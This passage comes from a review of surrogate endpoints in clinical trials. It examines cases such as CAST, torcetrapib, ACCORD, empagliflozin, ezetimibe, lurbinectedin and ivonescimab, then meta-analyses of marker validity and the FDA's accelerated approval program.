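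The investigators did not know why the drugs killed people. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely mechanism. Flecainide slows the electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle. In muscle that is short of blood, the signal already travels unevenly, and slowing it further can let it loop back and excite the same muscle again, which can start a fatal rhythm. Eleven patients on the drugs and 3 on placebo died of shock after a new heart attack. The difference may be because flecainide also weakens the heart's contractions.

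Moricizine had looked safer, so the investigators kept testing it in a second trial. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients not taking it.

Karakasis and colleagues accept these results but think doctors have applied them too broadly. Most CAST patients had had their heart attack within the previous month, and more than a third had received no treatment to reopen their arteries. Doctors have since avoided flecainide in many kinds of heart disease that CAST did not study. The evidence on those patients is mixed. In one large hospital database, patients with obstructed coronary arteries did much worse on flecainide and similar drugs than on sotalol (hazard ratio 3.80). In another study, patients with stable coronary disease were less likely to die within three years on flecainide than on drugs of a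 different class (9.1 percent against 19.3 percent). Doctors chose who got which drug in both studies, and since CAST they have had good reason not to give flecainide to their sickest patients, so the second study probably makes flecainide look better than it is.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

Population studies going back to the Framingham Heart Study found that people with more HDL, the so-called good cholesterol, had less heart disease. This encouraged drug companies to look for ways to raise HDL. Pfizer's torcetrapib blocks a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles. In the ILLUMINATE trial, half of the 15,067 patients, all at high cardiovascular risk, received torcetrapib, and all of them took atorvastatin, a statin.

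After a year, HDL had risen by 72 percent in the torcetrapib group, and LDL, the cholesterol that statins lower, had fallen by 25 percent. Both changes should have helped, but Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on the drug, 93 compared with 59 in the control group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.58, with a confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.19, and for major cardiovascular events it was 1.25.

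Other measurements in the trial partly explained the harm. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by an average of 5.4 millimetres of mercury and also raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. Neither effect is related to HDL, so the drug caused direct harm outside the marker's pathway. However, some of the extra deaths were from cancer and infections, which higher blood pressure would not cause. The trial also could not show whether raising HDL would have helped without these side effects.

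Other companies tested similar drugs that did not affect aldosterone, and their trials came close to answering that question. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third in a trial of 15,871 patients, and the hazard ratio for cardiovascular events was 1.04. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL in 12,092 patients, with a hazard ratio of 1.01. Anacetrapib also doubled HDL, and in a four-year trial of 30,449 patients it reduced major coronary events by 9 percent. The accompanying fall in other kinds of cholesterol would be expected to produce about that reduction by itself, so the rise in HDL probably contributed little.

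Niacin, a vitamin that raises HDL by a different mechanism, gave a similar result. *Assessment of the Role of Niacin in Managing Cardiovascular Disease Outcomes* (D'Andrea, Hey and colleagues, 2019) reports that US doctors were writing almost 700,000 prescriptions a month for it by the end of 2009. Two trials with 29,087 patients then found that adding niacin to a statin prevented neither cardiovascular events nor deaths, and in 2016 the FDA withdrew its approval for that combination. Niacin without a statin did better in older trials, but niacin also lowers LDL, so the benefit may not have come from raising HDL.

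Together these trials are stronger evidence against HDL as a surrogate than ILLUMINATE alone. Torcetrapib had an unusual toxicity that could reasonably have explained the whole failure. Drugs without that toxicity also failed to help, so it is more likely that HDL is mostly a prognostic marker and that raising it does little for patients.

### Intensive glucose lowering in ACCORD

People with type 2 diabetes have high blood sugar and a high risk of heart disease. Doctors track their average blood sugar over the previous two to three months with a blood test called HbA1c, and patients with higher HbA1c tend to have more heart attacks and deaths. The ACCORD trial randomised 10,251 patients, whose median HbA1c was 8.1 percent, to one of two targets. The intensive group aimed for below 6 percent, close to the level in people without diabetes, and the standard group aimed for between 7.0 and 7.9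 percent. Doctors could use any combination of approved drugs to reach these targets.

Within a year, median HbA1c had reached 6.4 percent in the intensive group and 7.5 percent in the standard group. After an average of three and a half years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), and the investigators ended the intensive treatment early. Fewer patients in the intensive group had non-fatal heart attacks (186 against 235). In a substudy, fewer also had worsening damage to the retina (7.3 percent against 10.4 percent), so HbA1c was a good marker for eye disease in this trial even though it was misleading about survival.

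Researchers still disagree about why more patients died with intensive treatment. Many suspected dangerously low blood sugar, which can disturb the heart's rhythm. Episodes that needed medical help were three times as common in the intensive group, and in both groups, patients who had severe episodes were more likely to die. But among patients who had at least one severe episode, the death rate was lower with intensive treatment (2.8 percent a year) than with standard treatment (3.7 percent). Recognised episodes therefore do not seem to account for the difference. Episodes that went unrecognised, for instance during sleep, might account for it, but nobody was monitoring blood sugar continuously.

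Others blamed the drugs for the deaths. In the intensive group, 91 percent of patients took rosiglitazone, which can cause heart failure, compared with 58 percent in the standard group. Twice as many patients in the intensive group gained more than ten kilograms. The investigators looked for a single drug that could explain the deaths and found none, but a trial that lets doctors combine drugs freely is poorly suited to finding one.

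A later analysis by the ACCORD investigators found that the extra deaths were concentrated among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7 percent. If low blood sugar itself were killing patients, the deaths should have been concentrated among those who reached the target. Intensive treatment may be dangerous for patients who cannot reach the target. But this analysis compares patients by a marker measured after randomisation, and those who did not respond may have been sicker to begin with.

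Chance could also have contributed to the extra deaths in ACCORD, since the confidence interval nearly reached 1. ADVANCE, a similar trial of 11,140 patients, lowered HbA1c to 6.5 percent in one group and 7.3 percent in the other, and found no increase in deaths (hazard ratio 0.93, confidence interval 0.83 to 1.06). Its doctors lowered blood sugar more gradually and used much less rosiglitazone, so the two trials do not contradict each other. ACCORD is good evidence against the strategy it tested in the kind of patient it enrolled, but researchers have not established which part of that strategy caused the harm.

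### Diabetes drugs that did more than their marker suggested

SGLT2 inhibitors are diabetes drugs that make the kidneys pass sugar into the urine. Their effect on HbA1c is unremarkable. In the EMPA-REG OUTCOME trial, 7,020 patients with diabetes and cardiovascular disease took either placebo or the SGLT2 inhibitor empagliflozin. After twelve weeks, HbA1c was a little over half a percentage point lower with empagliflozin than with placebo. By the end of the trial the difference had narrowed to about 0.3 points, partly because doctors could adjust patients' other diabetes drugs.

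Nobody would have predicted the patients' outcomes from those figures. Over about three years, 5.7 percent of patients on empagliflozin died, compared with 8.3 percent on placebo (hazard ratio 0.68, confidence interval 0.57 to 0.82). Hospital admissions for heart failure fell by about a third, while heart attacks and strokes changed little. The benefit appeared within months, much sooner than better blood sugar control could plausibly have prevented heart disease.

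The drugs evidently also work in some other way. They make the kidneys excrete salt and water, which reduces the load on a failing heart, and researchers have proposed several other mechanisms but have not agreed on one. DAPA-HF, a trial reported in 2019, tested the related drug dapagliflozin in 4,744 people with heart failure, more than half of whom did not have diabetes. The drug reduced cardiovascular deaths and episodes of worsening heart failure by 26 percent overall, and by about as much in people without diabetes, whose blood sugar it hardly changes. This benefit did not come through the marker, so a company that judged the drugs on HbA1c alone would have missed their more valuable use.

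Measuring HbA1c also did not reveal harms. In trials of canagliflozin, another drug of the same class, patients on the drug had roughly twice as many amputations as patients on placebo, mostly of toes. Later trials of drugs in the class did not consistently show this increase.

### Ezetimibe, where LDL predicted correctly

Ezetimibe reduces how much cholesterol the gut absorbs. The FDA approved it in October 2002 because it lowers LDL, and for more than a decade doctors prescribed it without knowing whether it prevented heart attacks. They had good reason to expect that it would, since statins lower LDL and prevent heart attacks. But ezetimibe lowers LDL in a different way, and statins might owe some of their benefit to other effects.

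The ENHANCE trial, reported in 2008, gave 720 people with inherited high cholesterol a statin, either alone or with ezetimibe, and used ultrasound to measure the thickness of their neck artery walls. LDL fell further with ezetimibe, but after two years the artery walls were no thinner than with the statin alone. This added to the doubt about ezetimibe, and some cardiologists concluded that it probably did not work and urged colleagues to use other drugs first. Only a trial that measured final outcomes could settle which marker was the better guide to the drug's effect.

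The IMPROVE-IT trial, reported in 2015, randomised 18,144 patients recently hospitalised with a heart attack or unstable chest pain to a statin alone or a statin with ezetimibe, and followed them for a median of six years. Average LDL was 53.7 milligrams per decilitre with ezetimibe and 69.5 without it. Over seven years, an estimated 32.7 percent of the ezetimibe group had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 34.7 percent of the statin-only group. The hazard ratio was 0.94 (confidence interval 0.89 to 0.99).

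The size of the effect in IMPROVE-IT, as well as its direction, was consistent with the statin trials. Across those trials, each LDL reduction of about 39 milligrams per decilitre went with 22 percent fewer major events. At that rate, the difference of 16 milligrams per decilitre in IMPROVE-IT would reduce events by about 10 percent. The observed reduction was 6 percent, with a confidence interval of 1 to 11 percent, which includes the predicted value.

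Patients and doctors may still find the benefit disappointing. About 50 people had to take ezetimibe for seven years to spare one of them an event, and deaths were almost the same in both groups. The fall in LDL correctly predicted fewer heart attacks and strokes, but the trial did not support using LDL as a marker for survival.

### Lurbinectedin

Cancer trials supplied two more cases in 2026. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes the case of lurbinectedin, sold as Zepzelca. In June 2020 the FDA granted the drug accelerated approval for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, based on how often tumours shrank and how long the shrinkage lasted. The evidence came from 105 patients, all of whom took the drug, and tumours shrank in 35 percent of them.

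A first large trial combined a lower dose of lurbinectedin with another drug and found no survival gain over standard chemotherapy, but it did not show whether lurbinectedin worked alone at the approved dose. The confirmatory trial, LAGOON, tested this by randomising 724 patients to lurbinectedin alone, a lower dose of lurbinectedin with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or a standard chemotherapy drug that the doctor chose. Median survival was 8.7 months with lurbinectedin alone, 10.9 months with the combination and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026, more than six years after granting it.

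Serious treatment-related side effects were less common with lurbinectedin, occurring in 35 percent of patients who took it alone and 64 percent of those on standard chemotherapy. If survival had been the same, many patients would have preferred lurbinectedin.

The gap between marker and outcome has two plausible explanations. Lurbinectedin may not shrink more tumours than standard chemotherapy, which also shrinks some of them, and a trial without a comparison group could not have shown whether it does. Or it may shrink more tumours without helping patients live longer, perhaps because the cancer soon grows back. In the 2020 evidence, a typical response lasted only about five months.

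Tarlatamab, which prolonged survival in the same disease, had been approved based on a response rate of 40 percent. No one could have predicted from a difference of five percentage points in response rate which drug would prolong survival. Tarlatamab's responses lasted nearly twice as long, which might have been a hint, but two drugs are far too few to establish that longer responses predict longer survival.

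The failure also applies to only one use of lurbinectedin. In a different trial, the drug prolonged survival when doctors added it to an immunotherapy drug as maintenance after the first round of chemotherapy, and the FDA's approval for that use remains in effect.

### Ivonescimab

With ivonescimab, the FDA faced the decision before approval. The drug is an antibody that targets both PD-1, which is a brake on the immune system, and a protein that tumours use to grow blood vessels. Its US developer, Summit Therapeutics, applied for approval in patients whose lung cancer had a mutation in the EGFR gene and had progressed on a targeted drug. The application rested on HARMONi, a trial of 438 patients that compared ivonescimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone.

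Summit Therapeutics (2025) reported median progression-free survival of 6.8 months with ivonescimab and 4.4 months without it, a hazard ratio of 0.52. Median overall survival was 16.8 months with the drug and 14.0 months without it, but the hazard ratio for death of 0.79 (confidence interval 0.62 to 1.01) narrowly missed statistical significance. The FDA had already told the company that it would need a statistically significant survival benefit. Summit applied anyway, and the agency rejected the application in November 2026. Gardner (2026) reports in *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug* that regulators decided delayed progression was not enough on its own to show that the benefits outweighed the risks.

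Summit argued that the trial had measured survival too early. Western patients joined late, and at the main analysis the investigators had followed them for a median of only 9.2 months. Fierce Pharma's *Summit Therapeutics updates ivonescimab survival data ahead of FDA decision date* (2026) reports that the hazard ratio for death among these 165 patients fell from 0.98 in April 2025 to 0.84 that September and 0.76 in June 2026. The hazard ratio for the whole trial was also 0.76 by then, and EconoTimes' *Summit Says FDA Rejected Ivonescimab Application Over Survival Evidence* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.015, which would normally count as significant. But Summit had not planned this analysis in advance. Regulators give such results less weight because a company that can keep reanalysing a trial until the result is favourable will sometimes find a benefit by luck.

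Summit had some reason to think the FDA might be flexible. Fierce Pharma points out that the agency had approved two rival drugs for similar patients, in 2024 and 2025, though neither had shown a significant survival gain.

Trials of ivonescimab in other lung cancer patients have produced more survival data, which make it seem less likely that the refusal was a judgement about the marker.

| Trial | Comparison | Hazard ratio, progression or death | Hazard ratio, death | Median survival, months |
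|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARMONi | Added to chemotherapy | 0.52 | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.01) | 16.8 vs 14.0 |
| HARMONi-2 | Against pembrolizumab | 0.51 | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.95) | 30.8 vs 22.6 |
| HARMONi-6 | Against tislelizumab, both with chemotherapy | 0.60 | 0.66 | 27.9 vs 23.7 |
| HARMONi-3 | Against pembrolizumab, both with chemotherapy | 0.70 | Not yet clear | Not yet reported |

Pembrolizumab and tislelizumab are established drugs that block PD-1 alone. The HARMONi-2 survival figures come from The ASCO Post's *Ivonescimab Significantly Improves Overall Survival vs Pembrolizumab in PD-L1–Positive Advanced NSCLC* (2026), and the HARMONi-6 figures come from CURE's *Ivonescimab Extends Survival in Advanced Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2026). For HARMONi-3, the newest trial, Gardner (2026) reports in *Summit shares rebound with frontline lung cancer data* that on 30 November Summit announced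 a clear delay in progression but only a "favorable trend" in survival.

HARMONi and HARMONi-2 found nearly the same effect on progression and fairly similar effects on survival, but only HARMONi-2's confidence interval for survival excludes 1. HARMONi is therefore weak evidence that the marker was misleading. The treatment may have improved survival, but the trial may have been too small or too short to confirm it. The other trials cannot settle the matter, because they enrolled previously untreated patients, and HARMONi-2 also excluded those with EGFR mutations. In all three trials with survival results, the effect on survival was smaller than the effect on progression, so progression-free survival would have overstated the benefit even where it predicted the right direction.

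### Why famous cases do not give a failure rate

Because these trials randomised their patients, a large gap between marker and outcome is hard to dismiss. Extra measurements often help to explain the gap, as blood pressure and aldosterone did for torcetrapib. The explanation becomes more convincing when a later trial removes the suspected cause, as trials of similar drugs without the aldosterone effect did. No such trial followed ACCORD, and the cause of its gap is still disputed.

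These cases are not a fair sample of all markers or all drugs, so counting them would not show how often markers fail. Most trials don't produce the data needed to detect a gap between marker and outcome. D'Andrea and colleagues found 119 clinical trials of niacin's effects on blood fats and cardiovascular risk, but only 17 documented any effect on cardiovascular disease. The other 102 relied on markers such as HDL, so they could not have shown that those markers were misleading.

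The drugs that get a long trial differ from the rest. Suppose 100 drugs improve a marker, researchers run outcome trials for the 20 they are least sure of, and 10 of these fail. The failure rate among tested drugs is 50 percent. Among all 100, it could be anywhere from 10 percent, if every untested drug works, to 90 percent, if none does. Publicity also makes failures seem more common, because a drug that unexpectedly kills patients becomes a standard teaching example, while a blood pressure drug that prevents about as many strokes as expected attracts little interest.

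Selection also hides cases in which a marker understated a drug's benefit more than cases in which it concealed harm. A drug that does not improve its marker is usually dropped, so nobody learns whether it would have helped patients, whereas one that does may go on to a large trial that can reveal harm. Understated benefits are therefore probably more common than the published examples suggest.

The best-known trials may overestimate the harm. Investigators stopped treatment early in CAST, ILLUMINATE and ACCORD because more patients had died in one group than in the other. Trials tend to be stopped early when chance has added to a real difference, so the estimates at that point are on average somewhat too large. This hardly matters in CAST, where the difference was big, but it matters more in ACCORD, where the confidence interval for the hazard ratio began at 1.01, just above the value of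 1 that means no difference.

Requiring outcome trials for every drug of a kind, promising or not, avoids much of this selection. From 2008 the FDA asked the makers of new diabetes drugs to show that the drugs did not substantially raise cardiovascular risk, which is why EMPA-REG OUTCOME took place and why other companies had to run similar trials. In a trial of 14,671 patients, sitagliptin lowered HbA1c by about 0.3 percentage points, about as much as empagliflozin had by the end of its trial, but had no effect on cardiovascular events (hazard ratio 0.98). Saxagliptin, in the same class, also left the overall number of events unchanged but increased admissions for heart failure by 27 percent. These trials deliberately allowed other treatment to keep blood sugar similar in both groups, so they provide little evidence about large reductions in blood sugar, but they show that drugs with similar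 small effects on HbA1c can have quite different effects on the heart.

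## Meta-analyses of how well markers predict treatment effects

Researchers pool trials that measured both a marker and an outcome to find out how well the marker predicts the outcome in general. *Clinical endpoints in trials of metastasis-directed therapy in oligometastatic cancer* (October 2026) covers patients whose cancer has spread to only a few places, which doctors can treat one by one with surgery or radiotherapy. In the 18 randomised trials that reported effects on both progression-free survival (the marker) and overall survival (the outcome), the correlation between the two effects was 0.80 (confidence interval 0.64 to 0.91).

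### What a correlation of 0.80 tells a regulator

Squaring the correlation gives a trial-level R² of 0.64, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.82, so effects on progression account for roughly two-thirds of the variation in effects on survival. Before a new treatment of this kind has any results, a regulator can only assume that its effect on survival lies within the range found in earlier trials. Learning its effect on progression multiplies the width of that range by √(1 − R²), or 0.60, which is a 40 percent reduction. At the two ends of the interval for R², the reduction is 23 or 58 percent.

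The surrogate threshold, the weakest effect on progression that predicts at least some survival benefit, was a hazard ratio of 0.79. If a new trial records 200 progressions or deaths, the standard error of the log hazard ratio is about 2/√200, or 0.14. The observed hazard ratio would then have to be about 0.60 or lower for the whole confidence interval to lie below 0.79. With 400 events, 0.65 would be enough. The threshold is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.87, and a cautious regulator who used 0.71 would require a hazard ratio of about 0.54 with 200 events. A 30 percent reduction in the rate of progression (a hazard ratio of 0.70), which many oncologists would welcome, would not be enough in any of these cases. Even a result that met the threshold would show only that the treatment probably lengthens life, not by how much.

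The German institute IQWiG, which assesses drugs for the country's health system, has a simpler rule. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) reports that IQWiG treats a marker as valid if the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation is at least 0.85, as invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or less, and as unclear otherwise. The table applies this rule to the October 2026 result and to figures from Buyse and colleagues and from *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025).

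| Marker | Final outcome | R-squared (interval) | Under the German rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year decline in kidney function | Kidney failure or a severe loss of function | 0.97 (0.82 to 1.00) | Valid |
| Disease-free survival, early HER2-positive breast cancer | Survival | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | Unclear |
| Protein in the urine | Kidney failure | 0.69 (0.08 to 0.98) | Unclear |
| Progression-free survival, cancer spread to a few places | Survival | 0.64 (0.41 to 0.82) | Unclear |
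| Progression-free survival, advanced colorectal cancer, 22 later trials | Survival | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) | Unclear |
| Complete response before breast cancer surgery | Recurrence and similar events | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) | Invalid |

The uncertainty intervals are too wide to tell how well most of these markers predict treatment effects. For protein in the urine, the data are compatible with anything from a nearly useless marker to a nearly perfect one.

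### Cancer

*The strength of association between surrogate end points and survival in oncology* (2015), by the oncologist Vinay Prasad and colleagues, collected 36 articles with analyses of this kind. They reported 65 correlations between survival and a marker's response to treatment, of which 52 percent were low (0.7 or less), 25 percent were medium and 23 percent were high (0.85 or more). This grading is more lenient than the German rule because it ignores confidence intervals. *Surrogates and missing data in cancer trials* (Heneghan, 2019) describes a later review, which Prasad co-wrote, of 89 combinations of marker and disease. The correlation was high in 12 percent of them and low in 38 percent.

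Heneghan's conclusion that most surrogates in cancer studies have little if any connection with survival is stronger than the figures support, because the "low" group includes correlations of 0.6 or 0.7. Systolic blood pressure would fall into the same group, because Lassere and colleagues' figure for strokes corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. Correlations also depend on how much the treatments differed. If every drug in a set of trials lowers blood pressure by about the same amount, differences in blood pressure can explain little of the variation in outcomes, and random error accounts for most of the rest. A low correlation makes these trials a poor basis for predicting the next drug's effect, but the marker may still be causally important.

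The FDA has often accepted cancer markers that nobody had tested this way. *Strength of Validation for Surrogate End Points* examined 55 marker-based approvals from 2009 to 2014. Trial-level analyses existed for only 19 of them, and 3 of those found a high correlation with survival.

Markers have generally predicted treatment effects better in early cancer than in advanced cancer. Kemp and Prasad cite an R-squared of 0.9 for disease-free survival after colon cancer surgery, based on 15 trials. Buyse and colleagues say similar markers have also succeeded in stomach cancer, melanoma and HER2-positive breast cancer. In most advanced solid tumours, tumour response and progression-free survival have failed as markers. For lung cancer, *Validating ORR and PFS as surrogate endpoints* drew on 136 studies and found that tumour response was a valid marker for survival only in patients' first course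 of treatment. Response predicted progression-free survival well, but progression-free survival is itself a marker, and at best a modest guide to survival with the newer types of drug.

A likely reason for the difference is that many patients whose early cancer never returns are cured, so preventing a recurrence often prevents a death. Advanced cancer usually grows again eventually, and delaying that by a few months may have little effect on when the patient dies. A marker also saves the most time in early cancer. In the HER2-positive trials, it took about six years for 20 percent of patients to relapse or die, and about thirteen years for 20 percent to die.

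### Effects look larger on markers

In *Comparison of treatment effect sizes* (2013), Ciani, Buyse and colleagues examined whether trials that use a surrogate report larger effects than trials that use an outcome patients care about. They compared 84 trials whose main measure was a surrogate with 101 whose main measure was a patient-relevant outcome. All had appeared in six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006, and the researchers matched them by disease area, patient population, journal and year.

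For yes-or-no outcomes, the average odds ratio was 0.51 in the surrogate trials and 0.76 in the others. If half of untreated patients have a bad result, an odds ratio of 0.51 would reduce that to 34 percent, and 0.76 would reduce it to 43 percent. Ciani and colleagues estimated that effects were 47 percent larger in the surrogate trials (confidence interval 7 to 101 percent). The surrogate trials were also more likely to favour the treatment (62 percent against 37 percent).

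Some of this gap may come from the way the trials were run. The surrogate trials were about half the size of the others and more often took place at a single centre, and small single-centre trials tend to report larger effects. When Ciani and colleagues adjusted for the number of centres, the difference fell to 28 percent, and the confidence interval then included zero.

The two groups of trials also tested different treatments, so the comparison can't show that any particular marker exaggerated a drug's benefit. A drug usually affects what it acts on directly more than it affects survival, which has many other causes, so the effect on a marker can be larger even when the marker predicts the outcome perfectly. The finding is a good reason not to assume that a 50 percent improvement in a marker means a 50 percent improvement in patients' prospects. Ciani and colleagues describe complete failures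 of surrogates as relatively rare.

### Chronic disease

In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked for published meta-analyses of clinical trials linking markers in the FDA's table of surrogate endpoints to clinical outcomes. They examined 37 markers for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer and found no such meta-analysis for 22 of the markers (59 percent).

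For the other 15 markers, they found 54 meta-analyses, which typically pooled about 18 trials and 90,000 patients. These covered 109 marker-outcome pairs. Only 59 of the pairs had a correlation or an R-squared, and 10 of those had at least one result in the high range. The other 50 had different statistics, such as the slope of a fitted line, and about half of these had a statistically significant result. A significant slope is evidence that the marker and the outcome are related, but it does not show how accurately the marker predicts the outcome.

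A marker with no meta-analysis may still be a good one. There may be too few trials to pool, or the FDA may have relied on data that companies submitted privately. But either way, doctors and patients can't check how well the marker predicts treatment effects.

### Markers with strong support

Chronic kidney disease often takes 10 to 20 years to destroy a patient's kidneys, so researchers wanted to use the rate at which kidney function declines as an earlier measure. They estimate function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Taylor and colleagues describe pooled analyses of individual patient data from 66 trials. The fitted line was approximately:

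log hazard ratio for the kidney outcome = −0.04 − 0.35 × (reduction in yearly GFR loss)

For a drug that reduces the yearly loss of GFR by 0.75 units, the regression line predicts a hazard ratio of about 0.74. For a drug with no effect on the decline, it predicts 0.96, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.01. A drug that doesn't slow the decline is therefore unlikely to have a large benefit to the kidneys. In September 2023 the European Medicines Agency accepted the rate of GFR decline as a marker for ordinary approval, and the FDA's table also lists GFR for that purpose.

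Part of this success comes from overlap between the marker and the outcome. Besides dialysis and transplants, the outcome included a GFR below 15 and a doubling of creatinine, a substance in the blood that doctors use to estimate GFR. When researchers left out the creatinine criterion, the R-squared was 0.92, but the interval grew to between 0.56 and 0.99, too wide to pass the German rule. The result also depends on how the change in GFR is calculated. Many kidney drugs change GFR as soon as patients start taking them, and measuring only the decline after that initial change reduced the R-squared from 0.97 to 0.55.

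Regulators accepted LDL and blood pressure without such high correlations. The case for LDL came from a consistent slope across the statin trials, and the case for blood pressure came from agreement between drugs that work in different ways. Taylor and colleagues rate systolic pressure as a considerably weaker predictor than the kidney marker. They also note that LDL appears less predictive for fibrates, an older class of drugs that affect blood fats.

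Minimal residual disease is a newer marker for multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer. A patient is negative if sensitive tests find fewer than about one cancer cell per 100,000 normal cells in the marrow. According to the FDA's *Minimal Residual Disease and Complete Response in Multiple Myeloma* (2026), newly diagnosed patients now live for a median of seven to ten years, and more than 90 percent respond to some modern treatments. Response rates that high leave little room for a better drug to show an improvement.

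In April 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 12 to 0 to accept minimal residual disease as a marker for accelerated approval in multiple myeloma. *Minimal residual disease in multiple myeloma* (2026) reports that earlier meta-analyses, all in newly diagnosed patients, had found R-squared values from 0.62 to 0.97, and that a later analysis of 15 trials found 0.70. These figures describe how well the marker predicts progression-free survival, so they don't establish that it predicts how long patients live.

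The evidence is less consistent for patients who have relapsed. The 15-trial analysis found a similar relationship in them, but *Evaluating Minimal Residual Disease Negativity as a Surrogate Endpoint for Treatment Efficacy* (Ntanasis‐Stathopoulos, Filippatos and colleagues, 2025), which pooled trials with 15,304 patients, did not. It found a clear association with progression-free survival in newly diagnosed disease (a slope of −0.35), but the association in relapsed disease was weak (−0.06) and could easily be due to chance.

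The FDA has nevertheless used the marker for relapsed patients, in granting accelerated approval to iberdomide in combination with two other drugs, as Shah, Miandad and colleagues (2026) describe in *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care*. Among the first 420 patients in the trial, 41 percent of those on the new combination became negative, compared with 21 percent on an established one. Patients could stay on iberdomide longer than on the drug it replaced, which gave them more time to reach a negative result, but Shah and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference. The trial has not yet shown whether patients on the new combination live longer.

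### Missing trials and random error

Pooled analyses rarely include all the relevant trials. Only 5 of the 36 articles in Prasad's 2015 review tried to find unpublished trials, and those 5 could use only 352 of 684 eligible trials. The same problem affects cancer screening, where researchers would like to use the number of late-stage cancers as a marker for deaths. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (2025) found that only 14 of 57 trials reported late-stage disease consistently and at the most useful time. If trials with disappointing results are less likely to report both the marker and the outcome, the published correlation will be misleading.

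Random error can bias the correlation in either direction. The relationship looks weaker than it is when errors affect the marker and the outcome separately, and stronger when the same errors affect both. Suppose that 20 trials test treatments that do nothing. In some trials, the treated group will by chance have healthier patients, and so both slower progression and longer survival. In others, it will have sicker patients and do worse on both. A plot of the 20 results would show a strong correlation, although no treatment had any effect to predict. Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) use theory and simulations to show that uncertainty in trial results can bias such analyses in favour of the marker, in *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*. The risk is obvious for progression-free survival, because every death before progression counts towards both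 that measure and overall survival.

Random error can also make a good marker look bad in a single trial. In the simulations in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026), trials detected an effect on advanced cancers 76 percent of the time on average, and an effect on deaths 37 percent of the time. At least 39 percent of trials would therefore find an effect on the marker but not on deaths, even with a valid marker. In a large British trial, ovarian cancer screening reduced the most advanced cancers without reducing deaths. That result alone is not enough to reject late-stage disease as a marker, although some people have cited it as proof that the marker is poor.

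### Crossover

Defenders of progression-free survival often blame its weak correlations with overall survival on crossover, when patients in the comparison group receive the new drug after their cancer progresses. Suppose a drug adds six months to a patient's life whether it is taken before or after progression. If nobody in the comparison group gets it, the trial will show a survival gain of six months. If half of them get it later, the gain will be three months, and if all of them do, there will be no gain. The effect on progression is the same in each case, because crossover happens after progression. A set of such trials would show a poor correlation between the effects on progression and survival, even though the drug always prolongs life.

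In advanced colorectal cancer, R-squared fell as patients gained more treatment options after progression, which lends some support to this argument. But the later trials also tested different drugs, so better follow-on treatment may not fully explain the fall. A stronger test would compare trials of the same kind of drug with and without crossover.

Crossover also can't explain every disappointing result. It can shrink a benefit to nothing, but it would not normally make patients who got the drug first die sooner, so it is a poor explanation for the shorter survival with lurbinectedin alone.

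Even when crossover hides a benefit, the result may still be useful. If patients live just as long when they take a drug after progression, waiting may spare them months of side effects, which a doctor needs to know when deciding when to prescribe it. But a health system deciding whether to buy the drug at all needs to know how patients would fare without it, and a trial with a lot of crossover can't show that directly.

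One possible compromise is to measure the time until the cancer progresses a second time, on the next treatment. Filis, Filis and colleagues (2026), in *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)*, note that earlier analyses found a sufficient correlation between this measure and survival. A second progression takes longer to observe than the first, so this measure saves less time.

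### Drugs with a new mechanism

Kemp and Prasad argue that regulators and doctors should use a marker only for the tumour type, stage of treatment and kind of drug for which it was validated, but such narrow groups contain few trials. The October 2026 analysis divided its 18 trials by the largest number of tumour sites a patient could have. The surrogate threshold was 0.80 in the six trials that allowed up to three sites, 0.54 in the three that allowed up to four, and 0.58 in the nine that allowed up to five. A precisely measured hazard ratio of 0.65 would predict longer survival in the first group but not in the other two. The groups contain too few trials to show whether the thresholds really differ.

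When a drug has a new mechanism, there may be no earlier trials of similar drugs to analyse. The meta-analyses that the FDA's advisers considered for myeloma did not include CAR T-cell therapies, which use a patient's own modified immune cells, and the agency says it is unknown whether the results apply to them. In its draft guidance, the agency prefers randomised trials that recruit all their patients before anyone analyses residual disease. The company can then seek accelerated approval based on residual disease while the same trial continues to measure progression and survival.

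## Records of drugs approved on surrogate endpoints

The FDA's plan for residual disease in myeloma relies on accelerated approval, a procedure that dates from 1992. Hundreds of drugs have gone through it, and their records show what happens when an institution acts on a marker and then has to check it.

### Provisional permission and the duty to confirm

The FDA created accelerated approval during the AIDS epidemic. People with HIV were dying while researchers waited to count deaths and serious illnesses in trials, so the agency agreed to approve new drugs based on laboratory markers and ask for proof of benefit afterwards. The early HIV approvals relied mostly on CD4 counts. The Concorde trial cast doubt on that marker in 1993, and the FDA later switched to viral load. According to *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, HIV treatments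 made up 23 of the 57 non-cancer uses approved this way up to 2018. Cancer later became the main use of the program, accounting for 83 percent of accelerated approvals between 2012 and 2021.

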